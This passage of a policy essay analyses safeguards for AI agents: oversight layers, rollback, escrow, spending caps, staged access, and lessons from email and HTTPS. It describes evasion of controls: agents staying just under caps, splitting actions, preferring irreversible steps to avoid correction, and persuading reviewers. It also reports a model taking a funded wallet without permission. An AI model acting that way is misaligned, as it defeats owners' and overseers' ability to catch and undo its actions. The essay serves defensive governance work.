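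The order was about who could use the models, so it did not test whether withdrawing a model stops a harmful agent. Withdrawal probably wouldn't stop one for long. An operator whose agent ran on Fable 5 could have switched it to another model, because the agent's tokens and payment cards were still valid. Comparable capabilities remained available elsewhere, which the commentary on the export controls gives as a reason the controls were hard to sustain. Because an agent's tools are separate from its model, a successor can inherit the agent's access, and the agent can keep working after it loses its original model.

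Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. The developer can stop offering the file, but existing copies still work. If a firm runs an agent on its own machines using GLM-5.1, Z.AI, which developed the model, can't stop the agent. The firm can, and so can the companies that supply the agent's tools, credentials and payments, to the extent that the agent depends on them.

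This also limits what "kill switch" laws can do. A bill that two members of the US Congress introduced in July 2026 would let the Homeland Security secretary order a company to slow down or shut down a dangerous system. Stan reports doubts that a switch is enough, partly because large models run in many data centres, some of which the company may not control. With a downloaded model, the government would have to find each operator and order it to slow down or shut down its copy.

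### Reviewing actions before they take effect

A reviewer can prevent some harm by rejecting an agent's action in time. Chan and colleagues use the term "oversight layer" for a monitoring system that detects when an agent needs outside intervention, together with an interface for intervening. The agent's user, a manager or a trusted automated system could then reject the action or give the agent information it lacks. Oversight layers also record who approved what, which helps settle responsibility later.

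Human attention is the main limit. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions a minute, the monitor flags 1 percent of them, and a person needs two minutes to review each flag. The monitor raises 60 flags an hour and the person can review 30, so 240 are unreviewed after eight hours. Chan and colleagues warn that people may ignore flags that are too frequent or complicated, and tend to trust automated systems without checking enough. An AI reviewer could keep up, but running a capable one costs money, and a cheaper one may miss more.

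Chan and colleagues suggest that AI companies could hesitate to let users restrict activities the companies profit from, such as agents making purchases or viewing advertisements.

### Snapshots, staged changes and compensating actions

The simplest rollback design restores a snapshot, a copy of the system saved before the agent acted. Patil and colleagues built an early version for language models, GoEX, in 2024. Chan and colleagues describe it as a runtime (the software that carries out a model's commands) that can return to a saved state.

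A snapshot can restore only what its owner controls. It can bring back a deleted file but can't recall an email sent outside the organization. If 40 employees have edited the same database as the agent since the last snapshot, restoring it erases their changes along with the agent's. The agent also shouldn't have permission to delete snapshots, because one mistake could then destroy both the data and the means of recovering it.

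With a staged commit, the agent prepares a change that takes effect only after a check. For example, an agent could draft 200 invoices that wait in a queue until an accountant releases them. Many businesses already handle orders in a similar way. Mohammadkhani and colleagues note that almost every online seller has a system that holds an item for a limited time before committing to the sale. An airline, for instance, releases a reserved seat unless someone issues the ticket by a deadline. An agent that reserves the wrong seat does little harm if somebody notices before the deadline.

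When a change has already taken effect, a compensating transaction offsets it with a second action, such as a refund, a return or a cancellation. This needs a complete record of what the agent did, and it can be expensive. If an agent books a $400 flight and a $600 hotel for the wrong week, and the cancellation fees are $100 and $150, cancelling both costs $250.

### Escrow, refunds and chargebacks

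Delayed settlement keeps a payment cancellable for a fixed time. Escrow goes further, because the money waits with neither buyer nor seller until a condition is met. Mohammadkhani and colleagues build on an escrow contract that Coinbase and Shopify introduced in 2025. If an agent books a plumber, it works like this:

1. The agent signs an authorisation, and the money moves into escrow with an expiry time.
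2. When the plumber has done the job, the operator of the payment system "captures" the money, which pays the plumber.
3. If the visit falls through, the operator voids the hold and the money goes back to the buyer.
4. If nobody does anything before the hold expires, the buyer can reclaim the money without the operator's help.
5. After capture, the operator can still refund some or all of the money until a refund deadline.

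The timing needs care, because a buyer who received a ticket just before the hold expired might get the money back too. The design therefore sets a deadline for delivery that falls before the expiry by at least a margin M:

M = Tₛ + Tᵢ + T_f + δ

Here Tₛ is the time the operator takes to send the capture, Tᵢ is the time until the blockchain includes it, T_f is the additional time until the capture is final, and δ allows for differences between clocks. If M is 10 minutes and the hold expires at 3:00, the seller must not issue a ticket after 2:50.

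The buyer still has to trust the operator, who could capture the money for a job the plumber never did, and the buyer would then depend on a challenge or refund. A refund could fail if the seller had already spent the money, so the operator can hold back a reserve or delay the seller's payout. Mohammadkhani and colleagues all work at XDC AI, the operator in their reference version. They leave measurements of a working system to later research.

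*A402* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) addresses smaller and faster purchases. Under x402, a seller can take an agent's payment and then withhold the result. In the system the paper proposes, code in a protected area of a processor makes a payment final only if the service runs and delivers its result. The prototype handled 2,875 requests a second with a delay of about 350 milliseconds. These figures suggest the protection need not make small payments slow, but they don't measure how much money buyers recover when something goes wrong.

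Both designs mainly protect a buyer from a seller who doesn't deliver. They offer less protection against an agent that buys the wrong thing. If the agent orders 50 bouquets by mistake and the florist delivers 50, the delivery meets the condition for releasing the money.

Card networks handle some disputes through chargebacks, in which the cardholder's bank takes a payment back from the seller. US law lets consumers dispute fraudulent credit card charges, but an agent's mistake doesn't fit this rule neatly, because the owner authorised the agent and may even have signed conditions that the order met. Chan and colleagues suggest that the parties could agree on terms beforehand, such as reversing a trade if an independent monitor decides that one agent hijacked the other.

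Easy reversals can also cause problems. Chan and colleagues note that merchants may struggle to predict demand if customers undo orders at widely varying rates. If somebody else paid for agents' mistakes, developers would have less reason to build good oversight, and users would have less reason to watch their agents. One remedy is to offer rollbacks as insurance, with a premium or a deductible, so that users still pay some of the cost.

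### An agent that spends $2,000 a minute

Suppose a faulty agent makes 100 payments a minute, each for $20, and an alert takes 15 minutes to reach a person, about as long as it took at OpenAI in September. By then the agent has made 1,500 payments totaling $30,000. Even if halting the agent took only 35 seconds, another 58 payments worth $1,160 would go through, and the halt would not recover the $30,000.

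With a cap of $500 in any 60 minutes, the agent reaches the limit after 25 payments, in 15 seconds. The payment company refuses the rest, so the loss is $500 when the alert arrives. If the cap instead resets on the hour, an agent that goes wrong at 10:50 can spend $500 before 11:00 and another $500 just after, losing $1,000 by 11:05.

A one-hour settlement delay doesn't prevent any of the payments, but all 1,500 are still pending when the alert arrives. The person then has 45 minutes before the first ones settle, and can save the whole $30,000 by stopping the agent and cancelling the payments. If cancelling each payment by hand takes a minute, they will save only about $900 in that time, so the delay is of little use without a way to cancel payments in bulk.

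The table assumes that someone stops the agent and cancels every pending payment at the stated time.

| Safeguard | Loss if someone acts after 15 minutes | Loss if someone acts after 2.5 hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | $30,000 | $300,000 |
| $500 cap in any hour | $500 | $1,500 |
| One-hour settlement delay | $0 | $180,000 |
| Both | $0 | $1,000 |

The delay can prevent the entire loss, but only if people respond within the hour. The cap always lets some money through, but it limits the loss even when nobody is watching. Over an unattended 60-hour weekend, the capped agent would lose $30,000, as much as the uncapped agent loses in 15 minutes.

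Each safeguard also gets in the way of honest business. A firm whose agent normally spends $5,000 an hour can't use a $500 cap, and a higher cap allows a larger loss. A seller who faces a one-hour delay must either make the customer wait or deliver before the payment is certain. The delay hardly matters for a parcel that ships tomorrow, but it defeats the purpose of instant payment when an agent needs a weather record in the next second.

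### Whether the same designs would contain successors

The faulty agent in the example is easy to catch because, with the cap in place, the payment company refuses 1,475 of its payments in 15 minutes. A more capable agent trying to keep spending could stay just below the cap, so there would be no refusals to alert anyone. At $499 an hour, it would spend almost $12,000 a day until someone noticed for another reason.

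An agent can get around any rule that applies to each action separately by splitting its actions into smaller ones. If the owner had required approval for every payment over $50, the agent could have made all 1,500 payments without asking. A cap on total spending is much harder to avoid this way, if it covers everything the agent can spend from. If the agent can use 40 accounts and each has its own cap of $500 an hour, it can spend $20,000 an hour.

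A stronger agent may also favour irreversible actions, even if it has no wish to escape control. Non-refundable hotel rooms are often cheaper, and sellers who accept payments that can't be reversed can deliver sooner. As an agent gets better at finding the cheapest or fastest option, it will tend to choose more actions that nobody can undo, unless its owner tells it how much a refund is worth. An agent that did want to avoid correction would have a further reason to prefer actions that take full effect before anyone can review them.

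Rollback is a less reliable safeguard against stronger successors than against weak agents, because it depends on somebody noticing misconduct in time, and more skilful misconduct takes longer to notice. If nobody notices for a week, a one-hour settlement delay stops almost none of the transactions. The cap on money would still apply, but it doesn't limit other kinds of harm.

Oversight layers have a similar weakness. An operator who installs a better model may leave the old monitor in place, and a monitor that could follow a weak agent's plans may be unable to follow its successor's. Reid and colleagues warn that some oversight techniques depend on properties of current models that may not persist. Human reviewers can't be upgraded, and a more persuasive agent could give them more convincing reasons to approve a bad action.

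Designs that stop the agent by default should hold up better, because they don't depend on recognising misconduct. In Control Room, for example, model output stops if the system fails. Credentials that expire every hour work similarly, as long as a system outside the agent decides whether to renew them. An agent that disabled the monitoring would then soon lose its own access. However, a fault in the control system also interrupts every honest agent that depends on it.

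Safeguards against irreversible actions are only useful if they work beforehand, either by withholding the permission or by requiring approval. If only 1 in 1,000 of an agent's actions is irreversible, an agent that takes 100 actions a minute would need about six approvals an hour, which one person could manage with some care. But somebody has to label the actions correctly, and whether an action is reversible can depend on what the agent does next. For example, copying a customer list to another folder is reversible until the agent shares the folder.

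## Building early or waiting for safeguards

Spending caps, approval steps and expiring credentials protect people best when they are in place before an agent gets the access they limit. Companies have often granted the access first. They could keep building now, while most agents still have limited abilities, or hold new services back until the safeguards are ready. Engineers added security to email and encryption to the web years after each launched, with very different results, so the two cases offer some evidence for both choices.

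### The case for building early

Weak agents make small mistakes, so banks and shops can find holes in their systems without losing much. They also get practice in settling disputes. An agent may place an order that meets the customer's signed conditions but isn't what the customer wanted, and a bank's staff can't learn to handle that kind of dispute until some agents have placed such orders.

Early building also affects which standards are adopted. Chan and colleagues expect infrastructure to spread mainly through existing networks, as when Google recruited large companies for its A2A protocol. They warn that smaller developers could lose even with a better design. A cautious developer who waits may therefore find that shops have already settled on a standard with no spending limits or identity checks. Switching to a better standard later would be hard, because the first shops to switch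 would lose customers who still use the old standard.

However, Chan and colleagues write that work on some infrastructure could wait, because it will be useful only when agents are more capable. Their example is commitment devices, which enforce promises between agents. One such device might collect money for a shared project and return it all if too few agents contribute. Such devices matter most when agents can negotiate and carry out complex agreements. Oversight tools and ways to undo an agent's actions are useful straight away, even to a single firm. This is a good argument for building those tools early, but it gives much less support to opening every kind of payment early.

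### The case for waiting

If agents get access before oversight is in place, people have to manage them without the means to do so. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe roughly this situation, drawing on an August workshop of 25 people from universities, AI companies, standards bodies and regulators. They write that the infrastructure to identify, track and control today's agents is still missing, although many protocols are in development. They also report that Cloudflare measured an increase of more than 1,700 percent in requests from AI agents. The starting point may have been very low, so the figure is better evidence that requests grew quickly than that there are many of them.

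The other worry is that firms will come to depend on agents. Suppose a firm lets an agent pay its 20 suppliers. In the first month, an employee could resume the payments in an afternoon. Two years later, the person who knew the suppliers may have left, and the firm may have 300 suppliers because the agent made them easy to manage. A regulator who then wants to restrict such payments will face objections from that firm and thousands like it.

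Chan and colleagues give an example of this kind of lock-in from the internet. Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to exchange information about the routes they offer, and any network can advertise a route it doesn't have. In 2008 a Pakistani internet provider tried to block YouTube inside the country and accidentally sent out routing information that took the site down worldwide. There is a version of BGP that verifies routes, but networks have been slow to adopt it, partly because it helps only when enough others adopt it too.

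Waiting has costs too. Honest customers go without useful services, and agents that work through ordinary screens carry on regardless.

### The Collingridge dilemma

The British researcher David Collingridge described the underlying problem in 1980. Early in a technology's life, people can still change it easily but don't know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are clear, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow". *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, attributes this later difficulty to the groups that form around a technology and have an interest in keeping it.

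Agents make the first half of Collingridge's dilemma worse. In his account, people learn about a technology as they use it, which works well enough for a bridge or a pesticide. But a change of model can alter the effects of agent infrastructure after firms have come to depend on it. Ten years of experience with weak agents might be little help in predicting what a successor will do with the same payment card. Researchers can avoid some of that ignorance by testing a stronger model with the same tools, as Anthropic did in its market for employees' belongings.

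In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling review Collingridge's proposals for dealing with the dilemma, several of which apply directly to agents. Collingridge recommended keeping several technical options open and choosing technologies that let people discover and correct mistakes quickly and cheaply. He called the cost of correcting a mistaken decision its "control cost". A bank can lower an agent's spending cap in minutes, so a mistaken cap has a low control cost. A mistake in a protocol that thousands of companies have written software for has a very high one. By this test, companies should take more care over shared protocols than over the limits they each set for their own agents.

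Collingridge also described a "hedging circle", using energy supply as his example. Planners fear a shortage, so they overestimate future demand and build enough power stations to meet it. Consumers then use more energy because it is plentiful, and the forecast looks correct. Companies building for agents may be in a similar circle. They are preparing shops and payment systems for agents that buy without approval, which most customers haven't asked for. If this makes such agents cheap and convenient, more people will use them, and the companies will seem to have predicted demand that they partly created.

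Genus and Stirling note that Collingridge wanted the people affected by a technology to have a say in it but did not explain how to identify them in advance or give them real influence. This is also a practical problem for AI agents, because a misbehaving agent may harm florists or bank customers who have never used one.

### Email without sender checks

Jonathan Postel's 1982 specification of SMTP, the main protocol for passing email between servers, included no reliable way to check who had sent a message. Free Software Magazine's *The history and future of SMTP* explains that this was reasonable at the time, because the internet was a small collection of military sites, universities and corporate laboratories whose operators could recognise one another. Connections often failed, so Postel concentrated on delivering messages reliably, which helped SMTP spread.

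The email protocol stayed compatible with its earlier versions as the network changed. According to *Real or Fake?*, a blog post from the security company TrustedSec, a modern mail server can still receive a message sent with the 1981 version.

Engineers eventually added three main checks. With SPF, the owner of a domain such as example.com publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail. With DKIM, the sending server signs each message. DMARC builds on both by letting the domain's owner tell receivers what to do with messages that fail, such as rejecting them.

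All three are optional for a domain's owner, and they spread slowly. *Lazy Gatekeepers* (2025), a study of faulty SPF records, cites earlier surveys that found an SPF policy on roughly half of the million most popular domains. EmailKarma's *Preparing Your DMARC Records for DMARCbis* notes that the original DMARC specification came out in 2015 as an informational document. Work on a revision began in earnest around 2019. According to *IETF Publishes Updated DMARC Specification* (2026), the updated version joined the Internet Engineering Task Force's standards track on May 20, 2026. That was 44 years after Postel's specification.

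Incentives explain much of the delay. A company gained little from setting up the checks while receivers ignored the results. A mail provider that rejected every unchecked message would have thrown away a lot of legitimate mail and driven its users elsewhere.

Google receives so much mail that it could require senders to authenticate theirs. It began requiring some form of authentication for mail to Gmail addresses in 2022, and its *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* reports that the number of unauthenticated messages reaching users fell by 75 percent. Google then announced stricter rules for bulk senders from February 2024. tech360.tv reports Google's later figures, a 65 percent drop in unauthenticated messages and 265 billion fewer of them in 2024. If the second drop started where the first ended, about 9 percent of the original volume remained. These figures don't measure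 fraud, because a spammer can set up SPF correctly for their own domain.

### HTTPS, added late and widely adopted

HTTPS encrypts the connection between a browser and a website, and lets the browser check that it has reached the right site. It dates from the mid-1990s, but two decades later most visits to web pages still didn't use it. Its use then grew quickly. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that HTTPS rose from 30–45 percent of page visits in Google's Chrome browser in 2015 to 95–99 percent around 2020. Worldwide figures for Firefox are lower, but they also rose, from below 30 percent to about 80 percent in roughly five years.

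Expense and effort both contributed to the long delay. A site needs a certificate, which an outside authority issues after checking that the applicant controls the site's address. Many authorities charged for certificates, and site owners had to install and renew them themselves. In September 2015 a nonprofit service called Let's Encrypt began issuing them free, through software that automated the whole process. *Shedding Light on the Adoption of Let's Encrypt* (2016) identified 503 domains that had moved to it from other authorities, and suggested that reluctance to pay was part of the reason. The Internet Security Research Group, which runs the service, also credits Squarespace and Shopify in *10 years* (2025) for building it into the websites they host. By September 2018 Let's Encrypt was issuing a million certificates a day, many of them for site owners who had probably never thought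 about encryption.

Browser makers pressed sites to encrypt by marking unencrypted pages as "not secure" and reserving new features for encrypted ones. In October 2025 Google announced that a year later Chrome would start asking permission before a user's first visit to any public site without HTTPS. Thompson and colleagues say that widespread adoption of HTTPS made such a strict step possible. In their trial, the median user saw fewer than one warning a week. In 2015 far more sites were unencrypted, so people would have seen many more warnings and might have learned to click past them.

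| | Sender checks for email | HTTPS |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit to someone who adopts it alone | Small until receivers act on the checks | Immediate, for the site and its visitors |
| Cost of adopting it | The owner must account for every system that sends its mail | Close to nothing once certificates were free and automatic |
| Who could insist | A few large mail providers | A few browser makers |
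| When they insisted | Gmail in 2022 and 2024 | In steps from the mid-2010s |

Signed web requests resemble HTTPS more than some other safeguards for agents do, because Cloudflare can check them without any work by individual shops. Delegation tokens are closer to email's sender checks, because the first shops to support them would see few agents that carry one.

The history of HTTPS is encouraging for late safeguards, but even the quick part of its adoption took five years. A safeguard for agents that began spreading now at the same rate would reach nearly everyone in late 2031, after the models behind those agents had been replaced many times. The last few percent also matter because, as Thompson and colleagues point out, an attacker needs only one unencrypted visit. Likewise, a capable agent looking for a shop that doesn't check signatures would need to find only one.

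### Comparing expected harm

Invented numbers can show what the choice depends on. Suppose that agents with ungoverned infrastructure would cause 100 units of harm. With governed infrastructure, on which people can trace, stop and undo what agents do, the figure is 40. With no agent infrastructure it is 20, since agents can still use ordinary websites. Suppose also that building early is equally likely to produce either standard. Then

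expected harm from building early = 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 40 = 70

If a cautious builder waits, there is some chance *q* that others build ungoverned systems anyway:

expected harm from waiting = 20 × (1 − q) + 100 × q = 20 + 80q

Waiting is better when *q*, the chance that others go ahead, is below 62.5 percent. This threshold changes a lot with the early builder's chance of getting the standard right.

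| Chance that building early produces a governed standard | Expected harm from building early | Waiting is better if *q* is below |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 88 | 85% |
| 50% | 70 | 62.5% |
| 80% | 52 | 40% |
| 90% | 46 | 32.5% |

The example counts only harm. Suppose any infrastructure, governed or not, also brings 20 units of benefit. Building early then has a net harm of 50 and waiting has a net harm of 20 + 60*q*, so the threshold falls from 62.5 to 50 percent.

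More importantly, the formula assumes that whatever others build will be ungoverned. If they had the same even chance of producing a governed standard, the total for waiting would be 20 + 50*q*, which is never more than 70. Building early to keep others from setting the standard therefore makes sense only for someone who is likely to set a better one, though most companies probably believe they would.

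The value of *q* depends on who is deciding. For a single firm deciding whether to support tool protocols or card payments by agents, *q* is close to 1 because others have already built both, so the firm's restraint would change almost nothing. A government can lower *q* by binding every company in its territory, though not companies abroad. For infrastructure that hardly exists yet, such as large markets in which agents trade with each other, *q* is not yet settled, and a few big companies could lower it substantially by agreeing to wait.

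### Firms, standards bodies and governments

Firms can act fastest. Visa can refuse to register an agent, and Cloudflare can change what millions of sites accept. Standards bodies such as the Internet Engineering Task Force and the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) can get competitors to agree on one design, but they can't make anyone use it. Agreement can also take a long time, as DMARC shows. Governments can force compliance, but they may lack the technical staff to write a good rule, and their rules apply only within their borders.

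In *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?*, a post for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, Alan Chan, the infrastructure paper's lead author, argues that private companies have enough reason to build most agent infrastructure without government help. Customers prefer agents they can control, so developers will offer spending limits, previews of an agent's actions and undo functions. Website owners want to keep out malicious agents while letting paying ones in, so they will support some form of identification. Agents are also more useful if they can work with one another, so developers have a reason to agree on protocols.

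He makes several exceptions:

- Governments must provide access to the systems that verify official IDs if agents are to present them. This is the only case in which he thinks government action is clearly necessary.
- Companies have weaker reasons to manage risks that spread across the whole economy, because customers don't choose an agent on that basis. If many businesses manage their stock with the same agent, one malicious instruction on a supplier's website could hijack all of them.
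- Companies may underinvest in security, favour some agents over others, or make their systems incompatible with rivals' to keep customers. He recommends that governments monitor these problems and intervene only if evidence of them appears.

Business interests can also distort the controls that companies do provide. Chan mentions default spending limits that are too high and undo buttons that are hard to find. He also notes that credit card users needed regulation before they could easily dispute fraudulent charges.

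Much of what companies have built, including AP2's signed limits and the budget caps from Amazon Web Services, fits his prediction. HTTPS, which he cites as a security improvement that private actors championed, is a more complicated example. The free certificates came from a nonprofit that depends on donations and sponsors and began with support from Mozilla, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Cisco, Akamai and the certificate company IdenTrust. Ordinary competition between certificate sellers had left most page visits unencrypted for 20 years. Private action may work well for agents too when someone pays for the parts that nobody can profitably sell.

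His advice to wait for evidence is weakest on economy-wide risks. He notes that US regulators standardised trading halts only after the 1987 crash, and that the council overseeing systemic financial risk was created after the 2008 crisis, so in both cases the evidence was a disaster. An emergency halt for agent markets would be easy to design before those markets are large, and much harder to impose once they are.

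### What public bodies did in 2026

The US government's main effort on agent infrastructure is at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the AI Safety Institute. ANSI's *Mitigating Risks of AI Agent Systems* (2026) reports that in January the center asked for information on how to measure and improve the security of agents. In February it launched a broader programme, which NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) divides into three parts. First, NIST holds meetings and writes voluntary guidelines to inform industry-led standards. Second, it works to remove barriers between agent protocols, while the National Science Foundation funds the security of open-source ones. Third, it researches how agents prove their identity, and in spring it took comments on a paper about identity and authorisation.

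These are sensible subjects, and a neutral body could help competitors agree on identity. But the programme has no power to require anything, and its stated aims are confident adoption, security, smooth cooperation between systems and American dominance of the technology. They do not include holding back access until a safeguard works. At the launch, ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) said that the guidelines would follow in the coming months.

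Other governments have mostly published advice or proposals, such as the Chinese regulator's guide that calls for a central platform for looking up agents. Hadfield and colleagues describe two proposals that would give agents more standing by creating companies that humans own but agents run. One is a bill before Argentina's Congress, and Delaware has introduced something similar. Such a company could be sued, which might help victims, but its human owners might also use it to avoid liability. It could presumably also meet requirements that an agent acting alone can't, such as having a legal name and a tax number. Lawmakers are therefore considering a large new form of access for agents before any common system for identifying them exists.

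The US government's June order restricting two of Anthropic's models was binding, but it left agents' tools, accounts and payment cards as they were.

### Opening access in steps

As a middle course between building everything now and waiting, companies could build the oversight parts first, then open each new kind of access only after a matching safeguard has passed a test.

Browser makers have done something like this by tying new features to security. *Secure Contexts*, a W3C draft, set out how browsers could enable powerful features only on pages that meet a minimum standard of security. In January 2018, Mozilla's *Secure Contexts Everywhere* extended the idea to nearly all new features that a web page could detect. Developers who wanted those features had to adopt HTTPS. Mozilla didn't restrict existing features all at once, but promised to consider the riskier ones case by case.

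Under Mozilla's policy, developers could expect a waiver if other browsers already offered the feature without HTTPS. Mozilla would have lost users by refusing, and would have protected few people. The same pressure applies to agents. If one card company lets agents spend freely, its competitors will find it hard to require a test first. Staged access therefore works best where a few companies control the access or a regulator applies the same rule to all of them.

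Testing is also harder for agents. A browser can tell at once whether a connection is encrypted, but a safeguard against a misbehaving agent may work only some of the time. Suppose a bank wants to raise an agent's cap from $50 to $500 once it has shown that it can catch and reverse bad payments. It plants *n* bad payments and catches all of them. Statisticians use a simple approximation for such a result, which gives 95 percent confidence that

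failure rate < 3 / n

After thirty clean tests, the failure rate could still be almost 10 percent, and the bank would need about 3,000 clean tests to bring that upper limit down to 0.1 percent. The calculation also assumes that real misconduct resembles the misconduct planted in the tests. A successor might try something the testers didn't think of, so the bank should lower the cap when the model changes and use the new model to devise the next round of bad payments.

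Hadfield and colleagues propose an identification system that would suit this approach. An outside registry would link each agent to its owner, and each business would decide how much information to require. A florist could ignore the registry for a small order, while a bank could check whom the agent acts for, which model it runs on and what tests that model has passed. Because the record names the model, the bank could refuse a successor until someone had tested it, provided the record was accurate and up to date. Hadfield and colleagues suggest stricter requirements for opening bank accounts, renting AI chips and making biological materials. They think companies could start with existing standards and no new law.

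They also want AI companies to publish regular "model deployment cards", perhaps every quarter, on how their models behave after release. These could cover misuse, cheating on tasks and attempts to escape control. Rare misconduct often doesn't appear in tests before release, so evidence from deployment would help a bank decide whether to open the next stage. The companies would be reporting on themselves, which is a reason to give auditors access to the underlying data.

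Building oversight first doesn't necessarily slow the adoption of agents. If customers prefer agents they can control, as Chan argues, better controls will persuade more of them to hand over a payment card. A firm that won't give an agent $5,000 might do so once it can cap the agent's spending and reverse its transactions. Giving agents more access under better controls can still be worthwhile, but anyone who builds safeguards to limit that access may be disappointed.

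### Which components suit staged access

Staging depends on whether somebody can withhold the access and how expensive a mistake would be to correct.

| Component | Timing | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Spending caps, approval steps, snapshots | Now | One firm can adopt them alone and change them cheaply |
| Agent IDs and signed requests | Now, with strict checks only for risky actions | They take years to spread |
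| Emergency halts for agent markets | Before the markets grow | No single company has enough reason to build them |
| Tool connections | Read-only tools, then narrow actions, then general-purpose tools | A server or gateway can refuse each kind separately |
| Card payments | Low caps that rise after tests | The bank or card network can decline a payment |
| Cryptocurrency wallets | Hard to stage | Anyone can create one without permission |
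| Devices that bind agents to complex agreements | Later | Most are useful only to more capable agents |

Agent IDs are the most debatable entry. A bad ID system could be as hard to replace as BGP, and a single registry would give its operator a lot of power. Waiting for a perfect design would probably be worse, given how long it took to add sender authentication to email. Starting with signatures that prove only which provider an agent comes from, and adding more where the risk justifies it, limits both risks.

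Cryptocurrency limits how strict the other stages can be. Hadfield and colleagues warn that tight restrictions on ordinary payments could push agents towards it. Since nobody can stop an agent from getting a wallet, they suggest training models to refuse to use cryptocurrency unless a human explicitly tells them to. This could prevent incidents like the one where an OpenAI research model took a funded wallet without permission. It would do less to stop criminals who give the instruction themselves or retrain an open-weight model to ignore the rule.

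Much of the access for tool connections and card payments is already in place, and taking it all back would disrupt honest firms. A good time to narrow it is when a firm changes models. The firm has to test the new model anyway, so it could put that model through the same stages.
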